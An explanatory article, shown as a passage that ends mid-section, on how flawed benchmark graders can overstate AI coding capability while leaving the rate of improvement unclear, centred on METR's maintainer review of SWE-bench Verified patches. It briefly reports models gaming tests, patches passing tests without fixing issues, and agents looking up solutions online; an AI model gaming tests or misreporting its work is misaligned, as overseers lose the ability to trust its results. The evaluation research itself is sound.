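# Level versus trend: why an evaluation can overstate AI capability yet leave the rate of improvement unclear

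## What is the difference between a capability level and a trend?

A capability level is how capable an AI model (such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude) is at a given time, on a stated measure. A trend is how fast that measure changes from earlier models to later ones; researchers also call it the rate of improvement, or the slope. Both usually come from the same test results, but a fault in the test can distort the level without distorting the trend. A test that is too easy to pass overstates how good each model is. It also misstates how fast models are improving if the size of the error differs between earlier and later models, and knowing the average error isn't enough to tell whether it does.

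### Benchmarks, graders and pass rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many models to compare their results. A task might be a question to answer or a fault in a program to repair. Marking attempts by hand is slow and expensive when there are hundreds of tasks and dozens of models, so many benchmarks rely on an automated grader, a program that marks each attempt as passed or failed. A model's pass rate is the share of tasks on which its attempt passes.

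SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark of this kind for software engineering. Its tasks come from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Users report bugs and request features on the website GitHub, where each report is called an issue. A programmer who has written a fix submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the benchmark consists of 500 issues from 12 Python projects that programmers had already resolved in this way. The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code, and must edit the code to resolve the issue.

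The benchmark grades an attempt with software tests, which are short programs that run the edited code and check what it does. Some of these tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and they catch edits that break an unrelated part of the program. The benchmark counts the issue as solved if the model's version passes both sets, neither of which the model can see. Nobody reads the code during grading. A maintainer would read it, and might object to things that no test covers. When maintainers of some of these projects reviewed code that had passed, they rejected much of it.

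Graders can also reject correct solutions. Some tests in the original SWE-bench did this, for instance by requiring the exact wording of a warning message that the issue never mentioned. To create SWE-bench Verified, which was meant to fix such problems, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks as vague, unfairly graded or otherwise defective, which OpenAI admits was probably overzealous. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the verified ones. Part of that rise may reflect an easier mix of tasks, though scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

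GPT-4o itself had not changed, which is why the definition of a level includes the words "on a stated measure". The measure also includes the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and try again after a failure. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold, on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes its own runs of SWE-bench Verified on a page of the same name. That page now carries the label "Flawed", and Epoch uses only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own computers.

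### From scores to a trend

One pass rate is a level. To get a trend, researchers plot the score of each model against the date of its release and fit a straight line through the points, usually the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. In symbols:

score = a + b × release date

The slope, b, is the trend. For pass rates, it is measured in percentage points per year, so a rise from 40% to 50% over twelve months is a trend of 10 percentage points per year.

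TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (January 2025) gives a crude two-point trend, in which the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. TIME attributes much of this gain to better scaffolds, so the figure describes models together with the software around them. The pace also could not have lasted, because another gain of about 68 percentage points would have put the top score at 140%, above the maximum of 100%.

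### Time horizons and doubling times

Pass rates cannot exceed 100%, so a benchmark stops being informative as models approach that limit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, has popularised a measure with no built-in upper limit, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

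They estimated it as follows. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Then they ran each model about eight times on each task. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so for each model the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the probability p of success on a task of length t:

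p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has an even chance of success.

By this measure, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, while o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The level depends on the success rate chosen. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

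METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that a time horizon, despite its name, measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model spends on it. Models tend to be several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who doesn't know the project yet. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

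Time horizons vary so widely that researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives these figures from METR's chart: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On an ordinary chart with one centimetre to the hour, GPT-4 would sit less than a millimetre above the bottom, and GPT-3.5 would be indistinguishable from zero. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from one minute to two minutes is the same as from one hour to two hours. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (a factor of eight) is therefore taller than the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (a factor of four), even though the first is an increase of three and a half minutes and the second is an increase of nine hours.

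A straight line on such a chart means that the time horizon grows by the same factor in each equal period. The natural measure of its slope is the doubling time, which is how long the time horizon of the best models takes to double. An increase from 2 seconds to 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or between 11 and 12 doublings. Over roughly six years, that is about one doubling every six months. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all their models, not just the two ends, and got a doubling time of 207 days. A later estimate by METR (2026), with newer measurements for the models since 2023, was 196 days over the whole series.

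More recent progress appears to have been faster. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the headline results from a report in The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is a level and the 3.6 months is a trend, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

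### Two scales and two graders

Suppose someone weighs 80 kilograms in January and 83 kilograms in June, but their bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. It reads 82 in January and 85 in June. The scale overstates both weights but still shows the correct gain of three kilograms, because the error is the same in both readings and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Now suppose the scale's spring weakens with use, so it reads one kilogram too heavy in January and three too heavy by June. It reads 81 and then 86. Both weights are wrong again, and so is the gain, which looks like five kilograms instead of three.

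Graders can go wrong in the same two ways. Suppose one AI model is released a year after another, and careful experts would accept the older model's work on 30% of tasks and the newer model's on 50%. Two automated graders, A and B, mark the same work.

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain over the year | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | 30% | 50% | 20 points | – |
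| Grader A | 45% | 65% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Grader B | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 15 points |

Grader A overstates the levels of both the older and the newer model by 15 points, so it measures the trend correctly. Grader B overstates the older model by 10 points and the newer one by 20, which makes improvement look 50% faster than it is. Both graders overstate by 15 points on average, so a study that reported only the average overstatement could not distinguish them. A check on the older model alone would be misleading, because B would look more accurate than A. To check whether a grader distorts the trend, researchers need to compare its scores with expert judgement on several models from different dates.

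### Chance error

Unlike the invented scores above, real scores are never exact. A model may score higher or lower by chance, depending on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark and on the particular run. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, often about two standard errors to either side, produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions.

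If a model passes 60% of 500 tasks, and the tasks are like a random draw from a larger pool, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points and a confidence interval of about 56% to 64%. Trends have intervals too. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. Levels can be much less certain than that. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little left to show the limit of its abilities. METR later marked all values above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

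These intervals usually account only for chance. Averaging a hundred readings from the faulty bathroom scale gives a precise figure that is still two kilograms too high. Likewise, a narrow interval around a pass rate is not evidence that the grader marks correctly.

### What rests on a level, and what on a trend

Some decisions depend only on the level. A company that wants to know whether a model can fix bugs without supervision needs to know how good the model is now, and how quickly it got there matters little. Deciding whether a model is safe to release is similar. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as one of several tests for whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A benchmark that understated the model's capability could have led OpenAI to rate its risk too low, which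 is part of why OpenAI repaired the benchmark.

Other decisions depend on how much time is left. A government that wants safeguards in place before models gain a dangerous capability needs to know the models' current level and how fast they are improving, since the date they gain that capability depends on both.

Occasionally the threshold is itself a rate. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a threshold Anthropic has set for itself, the point at which its own AI doubles the pace of its research, so that one year brings the progress that used to take two. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. By then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess was that, as of October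 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was a plot of test scores for Anthropic's successive models, in which the line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. If all those scores were too high by the same amount, the bend would be just as sharp. But if the tests had started to overstate each new model by more than the last around that date, some of the bend would come from the tests.

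## What did maintainers find when they reviewed code that had passed the tests?

In a note of 10 March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified's automated grader with expert judgement. Maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed code by five AI models from different dates, and METR concluded that they would reject roughly half of the code that had passed the tests. The study provides strong evidence that the tests overstate AI capability, but much weaker evidence that they overstate the rate of improvement.

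### A first comparison in 2025

The study grew out of a smaller one. METR (2025) took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them all, and its code passed the original human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. The four attempts that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one didn't meet the issue's requirements. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing attempt up to standard, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task.

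On the forum LessWrong, David Rein of METR warned readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously, given how few tasks there were. One reader of METR's post asked for a repeat with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted and for gaming tests.

The 2025 comparison also couldn't establish a trend, because it covered only one model. METR had seen the model make partial progress on documentation and code quality, and thought these skills might be improving as fast as the ability to pass tests, though from a lower level.

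### How the 2026 review worked

For the larger study, METR took patches (sets of edits to a project's code) from Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified instead of running any models itself. The five models, from oldest to newest, were the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The number of passing patches rose from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

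The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state when the issue was open. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. First, they had no continuous integration, the automatic checks a project runs on every proposed change, because those checks no longer work on such old versions of the code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. Second, they had to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any. The second exception favours the models, because all four passing attempts in the 2025 comparison lacked adequate tests.

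Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a given patch. This matters because knowing the author can affect a reviewer's decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed all automatic checks. When the change only added tests, 79.5% were likely to accept it from a human author and 61.5% from an AI. The gap was largest for changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. METR acknowledges that its maintainers could sometimes have guessed the author, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns.

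The maintainers also reviewed different models' attempts at the same issue, which might have made their reviews harsher or more lenient over time. METR compared earlier rounds of review with later ones and found no sign of either.

Maintainers never saw most of the patches that failed the tests. METR counted them all as rejected, which assumes that the tests never fail code a maintainer would accept. METR checked this assumption with 31 failing patches that maintainers did review. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. Correcting all the scores for that error rate changed little.

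One in 27 is thin evidence, though, because it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 19%, and METR didn't pick the patches at random. The benchmark is also known to contain some unfair tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit in which OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and treats the results as further evidence that tests can require things the issue doesn't specify. OpenAI chose tasks on which models performed inconsistently, so the audit can't show how common the problem is across all 500. If the assumption is wrong, some good patches were probably counted as bad, especially those from older models, which had more failing patches. Correcting for that would make the maintainers' trend even flatter.

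### The golden baseline

A maintainer's decision is partly a matter of taste, so METR needed to know how often its reviewers would reject code that was good enough. It mixed 47 "golden patches", the original human fixes that the projects had already merged, in with the AI-written ones. These 47 were a random half of those available, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR treats this 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers, and divides each model's merge rate by it:

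adjusted merge rate = merge rate ÷ 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is therefore 50%, meaning they would merge its patches half as often as the human-written golden patches. The golden patches all pass the tests, so the automated scores need no adjustment.

Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the golden patches, even though their own projects had merged that code. Their other ratings suggest that their objections were mostly about finishing touches. On average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to something they could merge, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there.

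The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and 81%. METR treats the baseline as exact when calculating its published standard errors. A rough calculation from METR's averages suggests that the gap between tests and maintainers would be substantial at either end of that range. It would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 with one of 81%, compared with 24 at 68%.

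Maintainers may also have recognised some golden patches, which had been part of their projects for years. If that made them more lenient, 68% is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

### The gap in level and the gap in trend

METR averaged the difference between the automated scores and the adjusted merge rates over the five models. It also compared the slopes of the two trend lines.

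| | Automated score compared with adjusted merge rate | Standard error | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 24.2 points higher | 2.7 | 19 to 29 points higher |
| Trend | rises 9.6 points a year faster | 5.5 | from 1 point a year slower to 20 faster |

The gap in level is nine times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Without the golden baseline, it would grow to 34.9 points. These figures imply that the maintainers rejected about six in ten of the passing patches, or a little over four in ten after adjusting for the baseline. METR rounds this to "roughly half."

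If the two scores were rising at the same speed, a gap in trend at least this large would appear by chance about one time in twelve, so the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. METR calls it only weak evidence that the trends differ, partly because the result changes when the sample includes only models that were the best available when they came out. In an appendix, METR converts the scores to time horizons and again finds a clear overstatement of the level but reaches no confident conclusion about the trend.

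The uncertainty matters because the estimate is large. The oldest and newest models are about 15 months apart. Over that period, the tests' overstatement would have grown by 12 points at the estimated rate of 9.6 points a year, but would have shrunk slightly at the lower end of the interval.

Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, doubts that the gap in level will matter for long. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argues that with AI capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall soon closes. This is reasonable if the quality that maintainers care about improves at a similar rate. But doubling times like these come largely from tasks with automated graders, and the study couldn't determine whether maintainers would see the same pace.

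### Why the maintainers rejected code

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Breaking other parts of the program was more serious, and a failure of core functionality, where the patch had bugs or didn't fix the issue, was more serious still. A few rejections fit none of these categories.

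The number of patches maintainers accepted, and their reasons for rejecting the rest, changed from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 30 to 51. Maintainers accepted many more patches, but they also found more that had passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing patches, yet maintainers accepted hardly more than before. Many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63 passing patches, and most of its improvement was in code quality, which the maintainers could see but the tests could not measure. GPT-5 had 61, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

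The gap doesn't seem to have widened steadily. Test results showed more progress than the maintainers' reviews did at one step and less at another, and a straight line fitted to five points depends a good deal on which models are included.

METR also checked whether the maintainers were just being fussy. It counted any patch that passed the tests and that the maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, even if the maintainer wouldn't have merged it. Only about 15% of the golden patches fell below that mark. The results were very similar, with scores still roughly half the automated ones and a trend about 10 points a year slower. If the maintainers had mostly been objecting to details, the looser standard should have closed much of the gap.

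Independent evidence also shows that tests miss real bugs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, about a fifth, which is a lot to fail on behaviour alone, before any review of style. Stricter tests can also be unfair, and for 53 of the 500 tasks the project first had to revise or remove new tests that were tied to details of the human fix.

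*SWE-Gate* (2026) converts demands that reviewers made during real code reviews into tests. Many AI repairs that passed the ordinary tests failed at least one of these. In one task from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, a patch can add the requested feature and pass the functional test but still fail a compatibility requirement raised in review, so rejecting it would have little to do with the reviewer's taste.

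### What the study leaves out

METR says it hasn't found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt at each issue and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally get feedback and revise. For this reason, METR doesn't present the study as a fair contest between AI and human programmers. It expects that better prompting and a chance to revise would fix many of the problems, especially those of style. It doesn't think people should stop using benchmarks to compare models, but it warns against assuming that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real issues.

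The setting was also artificial, which could affect the size of the gap. In normal work, continuous integration would flag many formatting faults before a maintainer looked at the code, and the author could fix them in minutes. In the study, a maintainer who noticed such a fault could only request changes, which counted as a rejection. The issues were also years old, so maintainers may have been applying current standards to old code. The golden baseline corrects for this only if the change in standards affects human and AI patches equally.

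All the patches came from one scaffold, an older version of Epoch AI's, which tends to produce lower scores than the models' developers report. METR guesses that the scaffold lowers the automated and the maintainers' scores about equally but hasn't tested this.

There were also only four reviewers, and the results for Sphinx and pytest each depend entirely on one person's standards. METR showed that the models' automated scores on its 95 issues closely match their scores on all 500, so the sample isn't unusually hard or easy. But that is little evidence of whether maintainers of the other nine projects are equally strict.

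A maintainer's approval is an imperfect standard because code that a project accepts can still contain faults that nobody checked for. For *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), researchers measured the effect of 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to speed up slow programs. Nine of the changes brought no significant gain or made things worse.

### Newer models

The study's most obvious limitation is its age. Its newest model dates from September 2025, and The Decoder pointed out when the study was published that much of the recent enthusiasm for AI coding concerned later models, such as Claude Opus 4.5. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the blind review with models released in 2026. The closest studies each lack something important.

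Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, the researchers checked the quality of the code with two programs that scan for likely faults and poor structure. They found no clear improvement in the newer model's code. They also compared an older and a newer model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and got the same result.

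This is weak support for METR's slower trend. One of the two scanning programs gave identical results for 66 of the 71 pairs, so the comparison had little chance of detecting an improvement. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that only the newer model solved, which are the ones that raised its score. It isn't clear that such programs measure what maintainers care about. The same program reported that half of the human fixes left the code with more problems than before, compared with at most 15% of any model's patches, even though maintainers had merged all of the human fixes.

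*Merged, Not Measured* has the advantage of using maintainers' real decisions. They merged 41% of the changes that coding agents submitted to fix slow code, compared with 80% of those submitted by people. But the maintainers could see who had written each change, so part of the difference may be due to the distrust of AI authors that reviewers expressed in the survey. The paper also compares agents with people, not with earlier agents, so it shows the level of agents' performance but not the trend.

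*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the AI company that makes the coding agent Devin. For its 150 tasks, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote down their own conditions for merging a patch. Some conditions are "blockers", and a patch that fails any blocker gets zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that also gives zero to runs in which the agent unfairly looked up a solution online.

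FrontierCode comes closer than ordinary tests to checking what a maintainer would check, and it covers 2026 models. However, tests and a language model, rather than maintainers, check the patches against the written conditions, so the grading is still automated and its accuracy could change as models improve. Lu and colleagues also don't report how often the same patches would have passed tests of behaviour alone. Without that second score, the results can't show whether the gap METR found has since grown or shrunk.

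## When does a consistent grading error leave the trend intact?

METR's review showed that the tests overstate how much of the models' code maintainers would merge. This error leaves the trend in percentage points unchanged only if the tests add the same number of points to every model's score, old or new. The error could be consistent in two other ways. The same share of each model's passing code might be bad, or bad code might have the same chance of passing whichever model wrote it. An imperfect grader can't be consistent in more than one of these three ways while models improve.

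In the formulas below, "true" is the share of tasks where careful experts would accept a model's work, and "observed" is the share where the automated grader accepts it.

### Additive offset

If the grader adds the same amount c to every score, then

observed = true + c

An error that adds the same number of points to every score leaves the slope in points correct. Grader A turned true scores of 30% and 50% into 45% and 65%, so the gain was 20 points either way. The error still changes proportional growth, because the true score rose by two-thirds while the observed score rose by only 44%.

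A real grader is unlikely to inflate every model's score by the same amount for long. It could happen on a benchmark where 15 of every 100 tasks have broken tests that pass anything, and no model can yet do those tasks properly. Every model then gets 15 points it didn't earn. But once models start to solve some of those tasks, they earn some of the points and the offset shrinks. It also has to shrink near the top of the scale, because a model with a true score of 90% can't have an observed score of 105%.

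### Constant acceptance share

Now suppose that the grader never fails good work, and that experts would accept the same share q of whatever it passes. Then

true = q × observed

A grading error is a proportional offset when the true score is a constant fraction q of the observed score. If q = 0.5, a true rise from 20% to 40% appears as a rise from 40% to 80%. The observed slope in percentage points is too steep by a factor of 1/q, here 2, but the proportional growth is right because the true and observed scores both double.

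The acceptance share stays constant only if the grader becomes more lenient as models improve, passing a larger fraction of the unacceptable work. In this example, 80 of the older model's 100 attempts are unacceptable, and the grader passes 20 of them, or a quarter. For the newer model, 60 of 100 attempts are unacceptable, and the grader passes 40 of them, or two-thirds.

This might plausibly happen because a weak model's bad patches often don't work at all, so tests catch them, while a stronger model's bad patches may work but be badly written, which tests can't detect. But the pattern can't last. If the acceptance share q is 0.5, the observed score reaches 100% when the true score is only 50%, and any further improvement in the true score has to raise q.

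### Constant false-positive rate

A third possibility is that every unacceptable attempt has the same chance f of passing, while good work always passes. The observed score is then the good work plus a fixed fraction of the bad:

observed = true + f × (1 − true) = f + (1 − f) × true

If the grader passes 30% of bad work (f = 0.3), a true rise from 20% to 60% appears as one from 44% to 72%. Both levels are too high, but the gain looks like 28 points instead of 40. A grader like this understates progress because it gives unearned points only for bad work, and better models produce less of it. Here, the overstatement falls from 24 points to 12.

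Researchers usually have to infer the kind of error from observed scores for several models and an expert check on perhaps one of them. Suppose a grader gives an older model 40% and a newer one 60%, and experts put the older model's true score at 20%. All three kinds of error could explain the older model's inflated score, but they imply very different trends.

| What stays constant | Its value, from the older model | Newer model's true score | True gain |
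|---|---|---|---|
| Additive offset | 20 points | 40% | 20 points |
| Acceptance share | 50% | 30% | 10 points |
| False-positive rate | 25% | 47% | 27 points |

Checking more of the older model's work would make the middle column more precise without making it any clearer which row is right.

### The Rogan–Gladen relation

Real graders also reject some good work. Let m be the share of acceptable attempts that the grader fails. The observed score is then made up of the good work that passes and the bad work that passes:

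observed = (1 − m) × true + f × (1 − true) = f + (1 − f − m) × true

This relation comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. Their correction solves the equation for the true share:

true = (observed − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

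In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues work through an example from East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants in a health study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study suggested that the test detects 94.1% of infections and gives a false positive to about 3.1% of people without HIV. The formula puts the true share at 2.4%, less than half the observed share.

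The correction is large because even a low false-positive rate can produce most of the positives when there are few true cases. If 24 of 1,000 people have HIV, the test detects about 23 of them but also gives a positive result to about 30 of the other 976. The same applies to a hard benchmark on which models rarely do acceptable work. However, the correction is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. The 3.1% false-positive rate comes from a single false positive among 32 uninfected people, and the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the figure itself.

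Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the relation to AI models that grade the work of other AI models. Their main example is a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so that

observed = 30% + 0.6 × true

This grader scores a model with a true accuracy of 20% at 42%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% at 87%. It overstates true accuracies below 75% and understates those above. As models improve, the benchmark can go from overstating their accuracy to understating it without any change in the grader's error rates.

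The factor 1 − f − m also scales the trend. In this example it is 0.6, so a true gain of 20 points appears as 12. As long as both error rates stay the same, any mix of errors makes the observed slope in points too shallow. If f and m add up to 1, bad work is as likely to pass as good work, and the observed score stays flat however much the models improve.

Some graders fail good work but never pass bad work. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, had an AI data-analysis system answer 153 questions with numerical answers, and a human reviewer judged 72 of the answers correct. A simple grader that took the last number in the output as the answer passed only 19 of those 72. A more careful grader passed 62, and one that used an AI model to find the answer passed 70. None of them passed a wrong answer. With f = 0, the relation becomes observed = (1 − m) × true, so the observed score understates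 the level and the slope by the same factor but shows the correct proportional growth. This holds only if the grader stays the same. If the benchmark's owners replaced the simple grader with the careful one between two models, the score would jump from 12% to 41% with no improvement in the models.

### Correcting scores with a sample of human marks

Methods for correcting scores also differ in the kind of error they assume. Lee and colleagues compare several methods, all of which use a sample of answers marked by both people and the grader. One adjusts the observed score by the average difference between the grader and the people, which assumes a constant additive offset. Another multiplies the observed score by the acceptance share, which it assumes is constant. A third uses the Rogan–Gladen formula, which assumes constant error rates.

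In a simulation where the marked sample was easier or harder than the real test, only the Rogan–Gladen formula gave the right answer on average. The simulation held the grader's error rates fixed, so this result isn't evidence that the formula will be right in practice. If the simulation had held the acceptance share fixed, multiplying by that share would have given the right answer instead of the formula.

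When a grader's error rates differ between models, applying the same correction to both can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the AI graders were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. With one grader, Gemma trailed by 12.7 points in the raw scores, and by 33 points with the same Rogan–Gladen correction applied to both models (95% confidence interval 19 to 49 points).

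This happens because the formula divides by 1 − f − m, which is close to zero when a grader is barely better than chance. A small mistake in the error rates then produces a large mistake in the score. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which used separate human marks for each model, got the direction right but made Gemma's lead about three times too large. Fiedler compared two models rather than a series, but any trend line depends on such comparisons.

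### A constant factor on the time horizon

With time horizons, a proportional error does no harm to the usual measure of the trend, because researchers read it from a logarithmic chart. If a grader makes every horizon k times too long, then

log(observed horizon) = log(true horizon) + log k

On a log scale, multiplying every horizon by a constant k adds log k, so the whole line moves up and keeps its slope. Suppose the true horizon rises from 10 to 40 minutes in a year, which is two doublings. If k = 5, the observed horizon rises from 50 to 200 minutes, also two doublings. The doubling time is six months in both cases.

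Graders mark attempts, though, not horizons. Whether their errors turn into a constant factor depends on the curve that researchers fit to the results.

If the grader that passes 30% of unacceptable work does so at every task length, a model's pass rate reaches 50% on tasks where its true success rate is only 28.6%, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286 = 0.5. In METR's formula for the curve, with natural logarithms and β (how steeply success falls as tasks get longer) equal to 1, these tasks are 2.5 times as long as the ones the model truly completes half the time. If β is the same for every model, this factor is also the same, so the measured doubling time is still correct.

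The same grading errors can therefore make progress look too slow in percentage points but leave the doubling time approximately correct. The doubling time is only approximate because the observed pass rate never falls below 30%, however long the task, and a standard curve can't fit that shape exactly. It can't be relied on if the false-positive rate depends on task length. That rate may well rise with length, since a long task gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes that no test covers.

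### Which kind of error fits METR's results?

We can check these possibilities against METR's figures from real reviews. METR's main gaps are adjusted for the golden baseline of 68%. Without that adjustment, the average gap in level rises from 24.2 to 34.9 points, and the gap in trend rises from 9.6 to 15.5 points a year (standard error 4.6).

METR doesn't state the average scores or their slopes, but the two pairs of gaps are enough to estimate both. The adjustment divides the maintainers' merge rate by 0.68 and leaves the test score unchanged, so the 10.7-point difference between the two gaps in level must be the amount it added to the average merge rate. The average merge rate before adjustment is therefore about 23%, and the average test score, 34.9 points higher, is about 58%. The same steps give the slopes. All the figures in the next table are calculated from rounded results.

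| | Tests | Maintainers, unadjusted | Maintainers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Rise per year | 28 points | 12.5 points | 18 points |
| Rise per year as a share of the average | 49% | 55% | 55% |

METR's counts of passing patches provide a rough check. The five models passed the tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 issues, an average of 56%. A straight line fitted to these pass rates by model release date also rises by about 28 percentage points a year.

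Measured in points, the maintainers' scores rose less than half as fast as the test scores before the adjustment, and about two-thirds as fast after it. Relative to their averages, the two sets of scores rose at about the same rate. The adjustment doesn't change this relative growth, because it multiplies the maintainers' average and slope by the same number.

Each kind of constant error predicts how much faster the test scores should have risen than the maintainers' scores, given the gap in level.

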